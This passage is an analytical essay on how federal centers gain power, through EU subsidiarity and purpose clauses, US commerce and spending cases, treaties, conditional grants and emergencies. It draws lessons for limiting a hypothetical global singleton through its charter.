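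Davies concluded that subsidiarity takes the center's aim as given and determines only which level can best achieve it. In his phrase, the member states get "a right to employment in Community service", with no say over whether the aim is worth what they give up for it. He pointed out that differences in contract law, school curricula and language make it harder to trade or move between countries. If the aim is to remove such obstacles, only the center can fully achieve it, so subsidiarity gives no reason against imposing English on the whole Union.

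Oates's test counts the 18 that the two regions lose under a uniform level, but the treaty test, as the Court applies it, does not. Once the center declares uniformity to be its aim, the regions cannot achieve that aim separately, so centralizing passes the test even if it saves nothing. The economists Inman and Rubinfeld (1998), in *Subsidiarity and the European Union*, read the principle more broadly, as a way to weigh competing objectives of government, so that the regions' loss would count.

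Davies traces the problem to the principle's origins in the Catholic Church, where everyone is supposed to share the same goals and the only question is who should do the work. A parish priest may decide how often the choir practices, but not what the Church teaches. The member states, by contrast, have goals of their own, which can legitimately conflict with the Union's.

One reply, from the Dutch jurist Paul Kapteyn, is to read more into the word "sufficiently". If decisions close to the citizen are valuable, a state might achieve an aim sufficiently even though the center would achieve more of it. Davies thinks this strains the word's meaning. A state that teaches foreign languages well has hardly removed the language barrier, and calling its efforts "sufficient" hides the real objection, which is that removing the barrier completely would mean giving up too much.

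Limiting the center to the aims listed in its charter restrains it only if those aims are narrow, and Davies notes that the Community's included "the raising of the standard of living and quality of life". A singleton with a mandate to prevent threats to world order could reach nearly as far, because by Hobbes's argument about rebellion even the schools would fall within that mandate.

Davies himself credits subsidiarity with encouraging the Community to write less detailed laws in the decade before 2006. Parliaments also use the procedure to point out drawbacks that he says the legal test leaves out. When the Commission proposed common rules for taxing large groups of companies, the Irish parliament objected that the plan would shift profits toward large member states. The Commission has to answer such objections but has no legal duty to give them any weight.

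Davies's remedy is proportionality, a separate principle that courts already use. The full test requires a judge to check that a measure helps to achieve its aim, that it goes no further than necessary, and that the benefit is worth the harm. Davies wants the harm to include the loss of national autonomy. He admits that judges are reluctant to weigh benefit against harm, because it means deciding which of two policies matters more. He also admits that states would be tempted to claim deep cultural importance for every rule they wanted to keep.

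Later events give Davies some support. In 2024 the Court struck down an EU rule requiring trucks in international transport to return to their home country every eight weeks, because the legislators had not shown they had enough information to judge whether the rule was proportionate. The Court checked the legislators' preparation but did not weigh anyone's autonomy. In the same year the EU's General Court held that Protocol No 2 gives national parliaments a role only on subsidiarity, not on proportionality, a judgment then under appeal. On that reading, the early warning system limits parliaments to the argument Davies considers weaker.

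A charter beneath a singleton could adopt his remedy by requiring judges to weigh each unit's loss of self-government against the center's gain. A very capable center could often show large gains, in lives or money. The units would then have to persuade the judges that their loss, which nobody can measure, was greater.

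## Listing the center's powers

A list of enumerated powers settles which powers the center has, and subsidiarity governs how it uses them. Every law the center passes needs a clause in the list that authorizes it. A law without one is ultra vires (beyond the powers granted), however useful it might be, and a court can annul it. How well the list protects the units depends on how the founders worded its clauses.

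### Four ways to write the list

The United States Constitution gives Congress a short list of powers in the eighteen clauses of Article I, section 8. They cover taxes, borrowing, commerce between the states, money, post offices, patents, war and a few other subjects. The last clause lets Congress make laws that are "necessary and proper" for using the other powers, and is the main textual source of implied powers. The Tenth Amendment (1791) leaves the remaining powers to the states or the people but names no subject that belongs to the states, so a state that objects to a federal law usually has to argue that the law falls outside the powers listed for Congress.

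Canada's constitution of 1867 has two lists. The federal list includes banking, criminal law, and marriage and divorce. The provincial list includes hospitals, property and civil rights, and the solemnization of marriage. The provinces therefore have subjects of their own, but when a law touches both lists, the courts have to decide which one it belongs to. They look at the law's "pith and substance", meaning what it is mainly about.

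India's constitution of 1950 divides legislative powers into three lists. Originally, the Union list had 97 entries, the state list had 66, and the concurrent list had 47. Both levels may legislate on concurrent subjects, but Union law normally prevails. The Union also gets any power not listed. India's lists are far longer than the American list of federal powers, yet India's center is stronger. The length of a list matters less than who gets the unlisted powers and whose law prevails in a conflict.

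The European Union's list is in Articles 2 to 6 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020). It sorts most of the Union's powers into three kinds:

- **Exclusive powers.** Only the Union may legislate, unless it authorizes the member states to do so. Examples are the customs union, trade policy, and monetary policy for countries that use the euro.
- **Shared powers.** Both levels may legislate, but the member states only as far as the Union has not. They recover the power if the Union stops using it. Examples are the internal market, the environment, transport and energy.
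- **Supporting powers.** The Union may support and coordinate what the member states do, but may not harmonize their laws. Examples are health, culture and education.

A special rule for research, space and development aid lets the Union run its own programs without preventing the member states from running theirs. This looks like a good model for preserving diversity, at least where the two levels' programs don't interfere with each other.

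Common European laws may reach schools and culture, even though the treaty's list of powers seems to rule this out. Article 2(6) leaves the scope of each power to other articles of the treaty, and some of those articles are not limited to one subject.

### Subjects and purposes

A clause can define a power by its subject, such as currency or defense, or by its purpose, such as making the internal market work. A judge can usually tell a law's subject by reading it. A law on school curricula, for example, falls outside a power over currency, even if education helps people manage their money. Under a purpose clause, the judge has to ask what the law would achieve, and a law on almost any subject might help achieve the purpose. Courts can interpret subject clauses broadly too, as they have with the American commerce clause, but the center still has to argue that its law concerns the subject.

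The Union's most important purpose clause is Article 114 of the *Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*. It lets the Union harmonize national laws through measures whose object is the "establishment and functioning of the internal market". Suppose one member state bans a food additive and another allows it. Manufacturers in the second country can't sell products containing it in the first, so the Union may replace both laws with a common rule on food safety. Similar reasoning applies to toys, privacy and consumer credit. Differences between national laws trigger this power, so legal diversity itself gives the center a reason to act.

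Article 114 excludes taxation, the free movement of persons and the rights of employees. Even so, Velyvyte describes a large literature on how the internal market power has spread into fields that mainly belong to the member states, including public health, social security and tax policy. Garben (2017) calls this "competence creep", which in its narrowest sense means legislating where the treaties give no specific power to do so. *The role of Article 114 TFEU in balancing fundamental rights* (2025) examines the EU's AI Act, which is based on Article 114, as part of a shift toward a "common regulated market" that also protects fundamental rights.

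Hungary has asked the Court of Justice to annul another such law, the European Media Freedom Act of 2024. According to the case summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, Hungary argues that the act does not really govern the economic side of the media and belongs under culture, where the Union has only supporting powers. The case was still pending in January 2026, when the civil liberties group Liberties (2026) wrote its observations on it.

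Article 352 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (EUR-Lex, 2016) goes further by allowing the Union to act where this is necessary to attain one of the treaties' objectives and the treaties have not provided the powers. Those objectives include social progress and solidarity between generations. In 1979, when the treaty did not mention the environment, the member governments used an earlier version of this clause to pass a law protecting wild birds.

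*The Good, the Bad, or the Ugly*, an article on digital finance, classes both Article 114 and Article 352 as "horizontal competences", but they restrain the center differently. Article 352 can be used for more purposes, but any member government can veto its use and the European Parliament must consent. It also can't be used to harmonize laws where the treaties forbid harmonization, or to pursue foreign policy aims. Under Article 114, a large enough majority of governments can outvote the rest. A government that dislikes a measure is therefore safer under Article 352, the vaguer clause, as long as the center respects the veto.

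Purpose clauses also affect how a center governs. Davies (2015), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the Shadow of Purposive Competence*, argues that they force the European Union to put narrow functional goals first and leave its politics no real choice of direction. A national parliament can restrict tobacco advertising simply because its voters disapprove of smoking, whereas the Union has to show that the restriction helps the internal market.

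### The tobacco advertising case

In 1998 the Union adopted a directive (a law that member states must put into effect through their own legislation) banning almost all tobacco advertising and sponsorship. The treaty did not allow the Union to harmonize national laws in order to protect health, so the legislators relied on what is now Article 114, arguing that different national rules on advertising obstructed trade and distorted competition.

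Germany replied that hardly any of this advertising crossed a border. It said there was practically no trade between member states in posters or in the parasols and ashtrays that tobacco firms supplied to cafés, and that less than 5 percent of magazines were exported to other member states. It also argued that the directive would end nearly all of the trade it was supposed to help, because the advertising it still allowed, at the point of sale, made up only 2 percent of the industry's advertising spending.

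The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Germany v Parliament and Council* (2000), annulled the whole directive. It held that the article gave no general power to regulate the internal market. A measure must genuinely aim to improve how that market works, and the Court set three conditions to check this:

- Differences between national laws and an "abstract risk" of obstacles to trade are not enough.
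- If the Union acts to prevent future obstacles, they must be likely.
- If it acts to remove distortions of competition, they must be appreciable. Otherwise, the Court said, the legislature's powers would be "practically unlimited".

The Court then found that a ban on advertising in newspapers and magazines could be lawful, because national restrictions were tightening and would probably obstruct the trade in publications. Some limits on sponsorship could be lawful too, since sports events were moving to countries that allowed it. But banning advertising on posters and ashtrays and in cinemas did nothing to help trade. The directive also did not guarantee that products which complied with it could circulate freely, since each state could still impose stricter rules. The Court could not keep the lawful parts without rewriting the directive, so it left that to the legislature.

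This limited the Union, but the Court also held that health could be a "decisive factor" in a measure that met the market conditions. The Union could therefore still legislate for the sake of health, despite the exclusion of health, if it could also show a benefit to trade. In 2003 it passed a narrower ban covering the press, radio, the internet and sponsorship with cross-border effects. Germany challenged that too, and lost in 2006. The member states kept control of posters and cinema advertising, the most local forms of advertising at issue.

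### The minimum wage case

The treaty gives the Union power over working conditions, but Article 153(5) excludes pay and the right of association from this power. In 2022 the Union nevertheless adopted a directive on adequate minimum wages. Denmark and Sweden, where trade unions and employers set wages by collective bargaining, voted against it, and Denmark asked the Court to annul it.

Advocate General Nicholas Emiliou, who gave the Court an independent opinion before it ruled, proposed annulling the whole directive. Hurst (2026) explains in *Minimum Wages in Soft Grasp* that Emiliou thought the exclusion covered any measure whose object is to regulate pay, even through loose and flexible requirements. He considered the directive's title a clear sign of its object. According to the Court's summary, *Advocate General Emiliou proposes that the Court of Justice should annul* (2025), he also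 rejected a broader treaty article as an alternative basis, because the legislature would be "taking back" a power the treaty had expressly withheld.

The Court chose a narrower test in its judgment of 11 November 2025, *Denmark v Parliament and Council*. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case-Law Digest* (2025), the exclusion covers only "direct interference" by EU law in the determination of pay. Setting a European minimum wage or making the level or components of pay equivalent across countries would be direct interference. A measure is not excluded merely because it concerns pay or affects how much people earn. The Court reasoned that a wider exclusion would leave the Union little power over working conditions.

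Two provisions failed this test, and the Court struck them out. One required countries with a statutory minimum wage to consider at least its purchasing power, the general level and distribution of wages, wage growth, and productivity when setting it. The other let countries index the minimum wage automatically only if indexation never lowered it. The Court upheld the rest of the directive. For example, countries where collective agreements cover fewer than 80 percent of workers must still draw up a plan to promote bargaining, because the directive requires an effort without prescribing the result.

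Hurst finds the test hard to apply, since directness is a matter of degree and the Court set no clear threshold. The Court seems to allow rules about procedure and forbid mandatory rules about substance, but a legislature can disguise a substantive rule as a procedural one. It is also odd that the four criteria failed, because they were only meant to guide governments, which could decide how much weight to give each.

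The annulled provisions probably mattered less than some that survived. Müller and Schulten, in *Minimum wages in Europe*, expect little practical change from the annulments, because most countries had just added the four criteria to their existing lists, and indexation had never lowered a minimum wage in the countries that used it. The directive still requires governments to use reference values to assess their minimum wages, and suggests 60 percent of the median wage or 50 percent of the average. Müller and Schulten, who support the directive, say such values contributed to substantial increases in Bulgaria and Croatia.

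On the Court's reading, the exclusion stops the center from fixing wages but not from influencing them. Governments keep a good deal of freedom when the center can't be sure how they will respond. But a center that could predict their responses accurately might choose procedures and reference values that reliably produced the wages it wanted, without interfering directly.

### Two clauses for a global charter

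Founders who want to give a singleton only the powers needed for humanity's survival might authorize it to "prevent weapons of mass destruction" or to "prevent catastrophic risk". Both clauses state a purpose, but the first names a class of objects, so it works more like a subject clause.

| Field | "Prevent weapons of mass destruction" | "Prevent catastrophic risk" |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | Yes | Yes |
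| Vaccine laboratories | Yes, where the work could produce a weapon | Yes, including ordinary accidents |
| Livestock farming | Hardly at all | Yes, because new diseases can spread from animals |
| Banking | Only payments for weapons | Yes, if a financial collapse counts as a catastrophe |
| School curricula | Perhaps advanced chemistry and biology | Yes, if some teaching makes war or revolt more likely |
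| Marriage law | No | Perhaps, through an argument about falling birth rates |

The weapons clause is already broad. Many materials and machines have both peaceful and military uses, so inspectors would need access to universities and factories. The center might also claim that preventing weapons means preventing the beliefs that make people want them, which would again extend its power to schools. The founders could block that argument by authorizing the center only to inspect specified facilities and seize specified materials.

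The catastrophe clause is much harder to limit, because almost every human activity has some small chance of contributing to a disaster. If a catastrophe would kill a billion people, reducing its probability by one in a million saves a thousand lives on average. A center could use a figure like that to defend quite intrusive laws, and nobody could check whether the true reduction was one in a million or zero.

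The conditions from the tobacco case would help less here. A court can reasonably require that an obstacle to trade be likely before the center acts, because waiting does little harm. But the worst catastrophes may be unlikely in any given year, and a center that had to wait until one was likely might act too late. Judges could instead require evidence that a law would appreciably reduce the risk. That would rule out some weak claims, though for dangers without precedent, most of the evidence would come from the center's own models.

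Founders could exclude subjects from the center's powers, as the European treaties exclude pay. If the charter excluded education, the Court's test of direct interference would stop the center from writing a curriculum, but might let it require every province to adopt a plan against dangerous teaching. Emiliou's test would bar that requirement if its object was to regulate schools, but the center would reply that its object was security.

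A narrow clause also has a serious drawback, because it can omit dangers its drafters did not foresee. A charter written in 1900 would not have mentioned nuclear weapons, and one written now would probably miss some future danger. In 1948 a United Nations commission addressed this problem by defining weapons of mass destruction to include any future weapon of comparable destructive effect. That definition covers new weapons but not, for example, a natural pandemic or an industrial process that turned out to threaten the atmosphere.

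As a compromise, the founders could list known dangers by subject and let the center add others only with the units' consent, on the model of Article 352. Requiring unanimity would let a single unit block protection that everyone else needed, so the founders might prefer a large majority and an expiry date for each addition. They could also limit what the center may do about a danger. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* describes a bounded authority that might have a mandate to monitor existential risks, a much smaller power than preventing them. The authority would still need a great deal of information about how people live, but any decision to change how they live would stay with the units.

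## How listed powers grow through interpretation and money

Amendments have added only a few powers to the list that the United States Constitution gave Congress in 1789, yet Congress now regulates farms, hospitals and workplaces, none of which are on the list. Most federal governments have gained power in a similar way. Courts have read their listed powers broadly, and the governments have signed treaties on subjects that belonged to the units and offered the units money with conditions attached.

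### Implied powers

In 1816 Congress chartered a national bank, although the Constitution gave it no express power to create banks or companies. Maryland taxed the bank's notes, and James McCulloch, the cashier of its Baltimore branch, refused to pay. In *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), the state argued that the "necessary and proper" clause covered only means that Congress could not do without, and that the government could collect taxes and pay soldiers without a bank of its own.

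Chief Justice John Marshall took "necessary" to mean useful or well suited. Another clause of the Constitution says "absolutely necessary", so the drafters knew how to set a stricter standard. On his reading, Congress may use any appropriate means that the Constitution does not forbid, as long as it pursues an end within its powers.

Maryland's reading would have left the central government almost unable to act. If either a bank or a network of tax offices would do the job, neither is strictly necessary, and Congress could create neither. Marshall's reading lets each power over taxes, war or commerce support many measures that are useful for carrying it out. He warned that the Court would strike down laws that used a listed power as a pretext for some other aim, though a pretext is hard to prove.

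The European Court of Justice found an implied power in 1971, in a case about truck drivers' hours. The treaty let the European Community make a common transport policy but did not mention transport agreements with other countries. In 1969 the Community passed a regulation on driving and rest times. Its six members then negotiated a wider European agreement on the same subject, known as ERTA, and the Commission objected that only the Community could negotiate it. The Court agreed in principle, holding that once the Community has adopted common rules, member states may not make agreements with outsiders that affect those rules.

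The Commission still lost, because the talks had begun before the Community acquired this power. But under the ERTA doctrine, an ordinary law on an internal matter can transfer part of foreign policy to the center without a treaty amendment. The member states later wrote a version of the doctrine into the treaty. The International Court of Justice had already ruled in 1949 that the United Nations had implied powers.

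### Adding up small effects

Roscoe Filburn kept cows and chickens in Ohio and grew some wheat. A federal law of 1938 tried to raise the price of wheat by limiting how much farmers grew. For 1941 Filburn had an allotment of 11.1 acres, but he sowed 23. The extra acres yielded 239 bushels, and he owed a penalty of 49 cents on each, or $117.11 in total. He used much of his wheat on the farm for feed, flour and seed, and argued that Congress's power over commerce between the states did not cover wheat that never left a farm.

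In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Roscoe Filburn, a farmer who grew wheat for his own use. A farmer who does this buys less wheat, which lowers demand and therefore the price. Filburn's wheat made no noticeable difference, but the Court considered the effect of many farmers doing the same. The amount of wheat used on the farms that grew it varied from year to year by more than a fifth of average production, enough to undo the federal policy of raising wheat prices.

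Once a court counts the combined effect of everyone who does the same thing, the center can regulate almost any activity, however small. For example, baking bread at home lowers demand for shop-bought bread, and looking after one's own children lowers demand for nurseries.

The Court set a limit in *United States v. Lopez* (1995) by striking down, five votes to four, a federal ban on carrying guns near schools. The government had argued that guns harm education and that badly educated people are less productive, which harms trade. The majority replied that this reasoning would also let Congress regulate the curriculum, and that having a gun near a school was not an economic activity, so the Court could not add up its effects on trade. The limit proved narrow. Congress passed the ban again in 1996 for guns that had moved in or affected interstate commerce, which covers nearly all of them.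 In 2005 the Court relied on *Wickard* to uphold a federal ban on cannabis, even for California patients who grew their own, as state law allowed.

*NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) concerned a law that required most Americans to have health insurance. Five justices held that the commerce power lets Congress regulate people who are already engaged in commerce but not order others to enter it. But the requirement survived because a different majority held that Congress could impose the penalty for being uninsured as a tax. Judges can therefore enforce the limits of one clause strictly and still uphold the same law under another.

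A center charged with preventing catastrophes could add up risks as the Court added up bushels. One amateur biology laboratory is almost certainly harmless, but ten thousand might not be. The *Lopez* limit would not help the units, because it depends on separating economic from noneconomic activity, and dangerous activity can be either.

### Treaties

In 1913 Congress passed a law to protect migratory birds, but two federal trial courts held that Congress had no power to do so. The United States then signed a treaty with Britain, acting for Canada, in which both sides promised to protect the birds. Congress passed a new law in 1918 to carry out the treaty, and Missouri sued to stop Ray Holland, a federal game warden, from enforcing it. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court upheld the law, reasoning that a valid treaty lets Congress pass the laws needed to carry it out, even laws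 Congress could not otherwise pass.

No state could have protected birds that crossed a continent, so the case for central action was strong. It was weaker in Australia's Tasmanian Dam case of 1983. Tasmania planned to build a hydroelectric dam on a river entirely within the state, and the dam would have flooded part of a wilderness on the World Heritage List. Australia's constitution gives the federal parliament no general power over the environment, but "external affairs" is one of parliament's listed powers. The High Court held by four votes to three that this power allowed parliament to stop the dam, because Australia had joined the World Heritage Convention.

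The dissenting judges feared that the center could take over almost any subject by signing a treaty about it. Their fear was reasonable, because treaties now cover work, health, education and the family. The center can enlarge its power over "external affairs" by signing more treaties, even though that power is defined by subject, which should make it easier to limit than one defined by purpose.

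Courts elsewhere have resisted the growth of listed powers. Canada's final court of appeal until 1949 was a committee of the Privy Council in London. It ruled in 1937 that the federal government could sign treaties on working conditions but could not legislate to carry them out where the subject belonged to the provinces.

Federal prosecutors charged a woman under a law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention after she put irritant chemicals on the door handle of her husband's lover, who got a minor burn on her thumb. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the law did not cover such a local crime, and avoided deciding how far the treaty power reaches. A charter that lets a singleton prevent weapons of mass destruction could lead to similar prosecutions. The treaty power would matter less, because a singleton would have no foreign governments to sign treaties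 with.

### Conditional money

A center can also pay the units to do what it cannot order them to do. In 1984 Congress voted to withhold 5 percent of certain federal highway funds from states that let anyone under 21 buy alcohol. South Dakota, which let 19-year-olds buy weak beer, sued. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld the condition without deciding whether Congress could have set a national drinking age directly.

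The Court required conditions to serve the general welfare, to be unambiguous, to relate to the purpose of the spending, and not to make the states violate the Constitution. It also warned that financial pressure could at some point become compulsion. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented, arguing that a drinking age has too little to do with building highways. By 1988 every state had adopted a drinking age of 21.

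A state can refuse such an offer, but its residents still pay the federal taxes that fund it. The state must therefore choose between getting some of its residents' money back on the center's terms and letting other states have it.

The Court first found a condition on federal grants to the states coercive in *NFIB v. Sebelius*. Congress had threatened to end all federal payments for Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes, in states that refused to expand it. This would have cost a typical state more than 10 percent of its budget, while South Dakota had risked less than half of one percent. Seven justices held that the threat was coercive, and the Court let states refuse the expansion without losing their existing funds. Ten states had still not expanded Medicaid in 2025. The limit therefore protected differences between states, but only against extreme pressure.

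### The dispute over state AI laws

The federal government has tried to use money against state laws on artificial intelligence. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws. TechInformed reported that states with such laws would lose access to remaining "non-deployment" funds in a $42.45 billion high-speed internet program. Trump also told other agencies to consider similar conditions on their grants, and he set up a Justice Department task force to sue states.

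The order named only one state's AI law, Colorado's, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The law required companies to prevent their AI systems from discriminating, even unintentionally. The AI company xAI sued to block it, and the Justice Department joined the suit in April 2026. In May, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with one based mainly on giving notice. The funding threat may have contributed little to this, because the governor had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it in 2024.

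Levy (2026) found in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that other states were increasingly regulating AI six months after the order, though with narrower bills than those that governors had earlier vetoed.

The order's funding condition has a weaker legal basis than the drinking-age rule. In *Dole*, Congress had attached the condition itself, in plain terms, but it created the broadband program in 2021 without any condition about AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither a president nor an agency can override state law in this way.

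By late November 2026 the dispute was moving to Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, now wants it to set a floor, so that more protective state laws would survive. States could then differ from the federal standard only by being more protective, and somebody would have to decide which laws met that test.

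It is also unclear how much money the order puts at risk. In September, the program had $21 billion left, some of which is now set aside for more connections (Neenan, 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). At the end of that month, states were still waiting to learn how they could use all of their funds (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*). A state that does not know how much it could lose may avoid legislating just in case.

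The same program already restricts how states regulate the internet. *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (Dayen, 2026) reports that a state that takes the money may not enforce its own broadband laws, including any it passes later, against funded providers for 14 years. California accepted $1.4 billion in November 2026 while disputing the terms. *California accepts big broadband money from Trump* (Johnson, 2026) cites an advocacy group's estimate that the terms could cost Californians up to $16 billion by 2040. If that estimate is even roughly right, the state made a bad bargain, but it gets the grant now and most of the cost would fall under later governors.

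### Measuring two centuries of growth

Famous cases may give a distorted picture because people remember the rulings that enlarged the center. A team of political scientists therefore built the De/Centralisation Dataset, which covers Australia, Canada, Germany, India, Switzerland and the United States from the founding of each federation to 2010. For every tenth year, they scored the units' autonomy in 22 policy fields, with separate scores for lawmaking and administration, and in five fiscal categories, for a total of 3,871 observations. The scale runs from 1, where only the center decides, to 7, where only the units do.

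In *Conceptualizing, Measuring, and Theorizing Dynamic De/Centralization in Federations*, Dardanelli, Kincaid and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that the scores depend partly on individual judgment. They had outside experts check the scores.

*Dynamic De/Centralization in Federations* (Dardanelli, Kincaid and colleagues, 2019) confirms that centers tend to grow. Every legislative change in Australia and Switzerland moved power toward the center, as did 89 percent of those in the United States. More than three quarters of legislative changes were shifts of a single point on the study's scale. A field can thus go from almost entirely local (6) to mostly central (3) in three steps spread over a century, none of them large enough to alarm many people. Wars and economic crises sometimes sped up the process, but many steps happened without either.

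Court rulings were crucial to the growth of central power in the United States and important in Australia, Canada and India. Money granted with conditions mattered most in Australia and less in the United States. Treaties played a minor part nearly everywhere. The units kept more control over their finances than over their laws, and they increasingly administered the center's policies. Schools and law enforcement were still the least centralized fields in 2010, which is encouraging for cultural diversity.

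The most awkward result for people who write constitutions is that the institutional features they choose did not predict how far power moved, or in which direction:

| Federation | Who holds residual powers | Referendum needed to amend the constitution | Units in 2010 | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Units | No | 50 | Much more centralized |
| Switzerland | Units | Yes | 26 | Much more centralized |
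| Australia | Units | Yes | 6 | Much more centralized |
| Germany | Units | No | 16 | Somewhat more centralized |
| India | Center | No | 28 | Somewhat more centralized |
| Canada | Center | No | 10 | Slightly less centralized |

The three federations that centralized most all gave residual powers to their units, and two of them required referendums to amend their constitutions. Australia had the fewest units. Scholars had expected all three features to help units keep their autonomy. These federations centralized more partly because they began with weak centers, which had more room to grow, but a strong center can also lose power, as Canada's did.

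Two other factors mattered more. The first was the attitude of the courts, which favored the center in some periods and the units in others. Citing other scholars, the researchers add that judges seldom stray far from public opinion and the wishes of elected majorities. The second was how strongly citizens identified with their unit compared with the federation. This fits the political scientist Jenna Bednar's view that a "federal culture" is the best safeguard against encroachment.

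Constitutional text may still matter more than the table suggests. All six federations have a written division of powers, so comparing them cannot show how far their centers would have grown without one. Institutions also affected how power moved. Switzerland centralized about as much as the United States, but it did so mainly through constitutional amendments, each of which needed a majority of voters and of cantons.

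### Canada and five less stable federations

Canada began as the most centralized of the four older federations and ended as the least centralized of all six. Dardanelli and colleagues attribute this to a combination of conditions. Canada has few provinces, most of them large, with powerful governments and only weakly integrated economies. Residents identify strongly with their provinces, above all in Quebec, where many see themselves as a separate nation. The parliamentary system also helped by letting provincial leaders bargain directly with the federal government.

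Courts contributed too. By far the largest shift was in employment relations, where the Privy Council in London struck down a Canadian federal law on labor disputes in 1925. Its judges did not answer to Canadian voters or politicians.

Several of these conditions would be hard to write into a charter. Founders can draw borders around peoples who already feel distinct, but they cannot create that feeling. A singleton with one world market and a common language might gradually weaken it without breaking any rule.

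All six federations were stable democracies, so *Authoritarianism, democracy and de/Centralization in federations* (Dardanelli, Kincaid and colleagues, 2023) examined five that had also had periods of authoritarian rule: Argentina, Brazil, Mexico, Nigeria and Pakistan. By 2020, legislative power was more centralized in all five than at their founding. The average shift across the 22 fields ranged from 2.38 points in Argentina to 0.36 in Pakistan, where strong regional identities helped bring about a transfer of power to the provinces in 2010.

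Authoritarian rulers damaged the units' own institutions more than their powers over policy. Many abolished elected state or provincial governments, often taking the score from 7 to 1 in a single step, and later regimes restored those governments. Policy powers usually changed more gradually, and some dictatorships returned powers to the units. Argentina's military rulers of 1955 to 1957, for instance, decentralized to undo the economic controls of their predecessor, Juan Perón.

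The threat of secession seems to have restrained the center in Canada, but Biafra's attempt to secede from Nigeria and Bangladesh's from Pakistan led to war and more central control. A singleton that treats secession as a threat to its supremacy would probably respond more like Nigeria than like Canada.

### Growth that voters wanted

A central government can grow without the constitution having failed. Dardanelli and colleagues found that rising expectations of government helped drive this growth, as citizens came to want similar pensions and health care wherever they lived. Even the wheat quotas had the support of 81 percent of the farmers who voted in a 1941 referendum. Limiting a modern government to the tasks it had in 1789 would have frustrated most of the people the list of powers was supposed to protect.

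But a national majority may want uniformity where one province wants to be different, and a division of powers is meant to secure that province's consent. Public demand also limits a center that has to win elections, since the center gains little from taking over what voters prefer to keep local. A singleton that did not depend on votes would lack this restraint.

Civil rights law is the best example of growth in federal power that ended local abuses. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned racial segregation in hotels and restaurants across the United States. The Supreme Court upheld the ban under the commerce power, partly by relying on *Wickard* to add up the effects of many small restaurants that refused to serve Black customers. The act also denied federal money to schools that discriminated. In 1964 barely one in a hundred Black children in the former Confederate states went to school with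 white children. By 1968, after Congress had greatly increased school funding and courts had ordered more integration, about a third did. People who wanted tighter limits on the commerce and spending powers would have needed another way to achieve this.

The Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868, offered a more direct way in principle. It guarantees equal protection of the laws and expressly gives Congress the power to enforce that guarantee. Congress used that power in 1875 to ban segregation in inns, theaters and public transport. The Supreme Court struck down the ban in 1883, holding that the amendment covered discrimination by states but not by private businesses. In 1964, a more sympathetic Court upheld a similar ban under Congress's power to regulate interstate trade. Founders who want a center to protect minorities should list that power explicitly, but they will still depend on judges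 who are willing to let the center use it.

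## How emergencies enlarge the center

Court rulings and conditional grants usually enlarge a center gradually. A war or a financial crash can do it within weeks, because people who would normally resist central power want somebody to act. Many constitutions and ordinary laws give the center extra powers for an emergency on the understanding that it will give them up afterwards, but governments often keep some of them.

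### Higgs's ratchet

The economist and historian Robert Higgs gave the best-known account of this in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He compared the growth of government to a ratchet, a wheel that turns freely in only one direction. A passage that Lanke (2014) quotes from the book divides each episode into five stages:

1. Before the crisis, government grows at its normal rate.
2. The crisis begins and government expands quickly.
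3. Government stays large while the crisis lasts.
4. The crisis passes and government retreats part of the way.
5. Normal growth resumes from a higher level.

"Higher" here means higher than government power would have been without the crisis, as Higgs explained in an interview quoted in the Ron Paul Institute's *Coronavirus Crackdowns and the Ratchet Effect* (2021). Suppose an index of government power starts at 100 and normally grows by 2 percent a year, reaching about 122 after ten peaceful years. If a war pushes it to 160 and it falls back to 135 by the tenth year, the ratchet accounts for 13 of the 35 points of growth. The 122 is only an estimate, because nobody can observe the same ten years without the war.

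According to the Independent Institute, which publishes the book, Higgs thought crises left people more willing to accept a large government. Hall (2025) describes an extension of the model to "compounded" crises, in which several overlapping emergencies, real or perceived, add to the growth of government. The main example is the American nuclear arsenal.

Higgs would be wrong about a particular crisis if government afterwards returned to its old path. His theory would matter less if centers grew just as fast without crises, or if crises only hastened changes that were coming anyway. Spending figures cannot settle this, because Higgs cared mainly about coercive power, and a law that lets officials fix prices, for example, costs almost nothing to pass. The review *Delineating the Dead Hand of the Past* points out that such power often leaves little trace in economic statistics.

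The De/Centralisation Dataset offers a better test in this respect, because most of its scores measure authority over policy. Dardanelli and colleagues concluded that the history of their six federations "only mildly supports" the view that wars and economic crises were major causes of centralization. They pointed out that many steps toward centralization happened without any shock, that similar shocks had different effects in different countries, and that after some wars the units regained much of what they had lost.

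This seriously challenges the view that emergencies are the main reason centers grow. It weakens Higgs's argument less, because he was writing about government's power over citizens, while the dataset measures the center's power over the units. A crisis could enlarge both levels of government at once. The scores also describe the end of each decade, so they miss powers that a center took in 1941 and returned by 1949.

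### Income tax in wartime Australia

Before the Second World War, Australia's federal government and its states both taxed income. In 1942 the federal parliament raised the federal income tax to roughly what the two levels of government had been collecting together. It offered each state that stopped taxing income a grant to replace the lost revenue. It also required taxpayers to pay the federal tax before any state tax, and let the federal government take over the states' tax offices and staff.

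A state could still legally tax income, but it would lose the grant and its residents would in effect pay twice. Four states sued, but the High Court upheld the scheme in *South Australia v Commonwealth* (1942), the First Uniform Tax Case. Chief Justice John Latham acknowledged that the center could use the same method to make the states almost completely dependent on it. But he held that the tax and the grants rested on ordinary federal powers, so they did not need a war to justify them.

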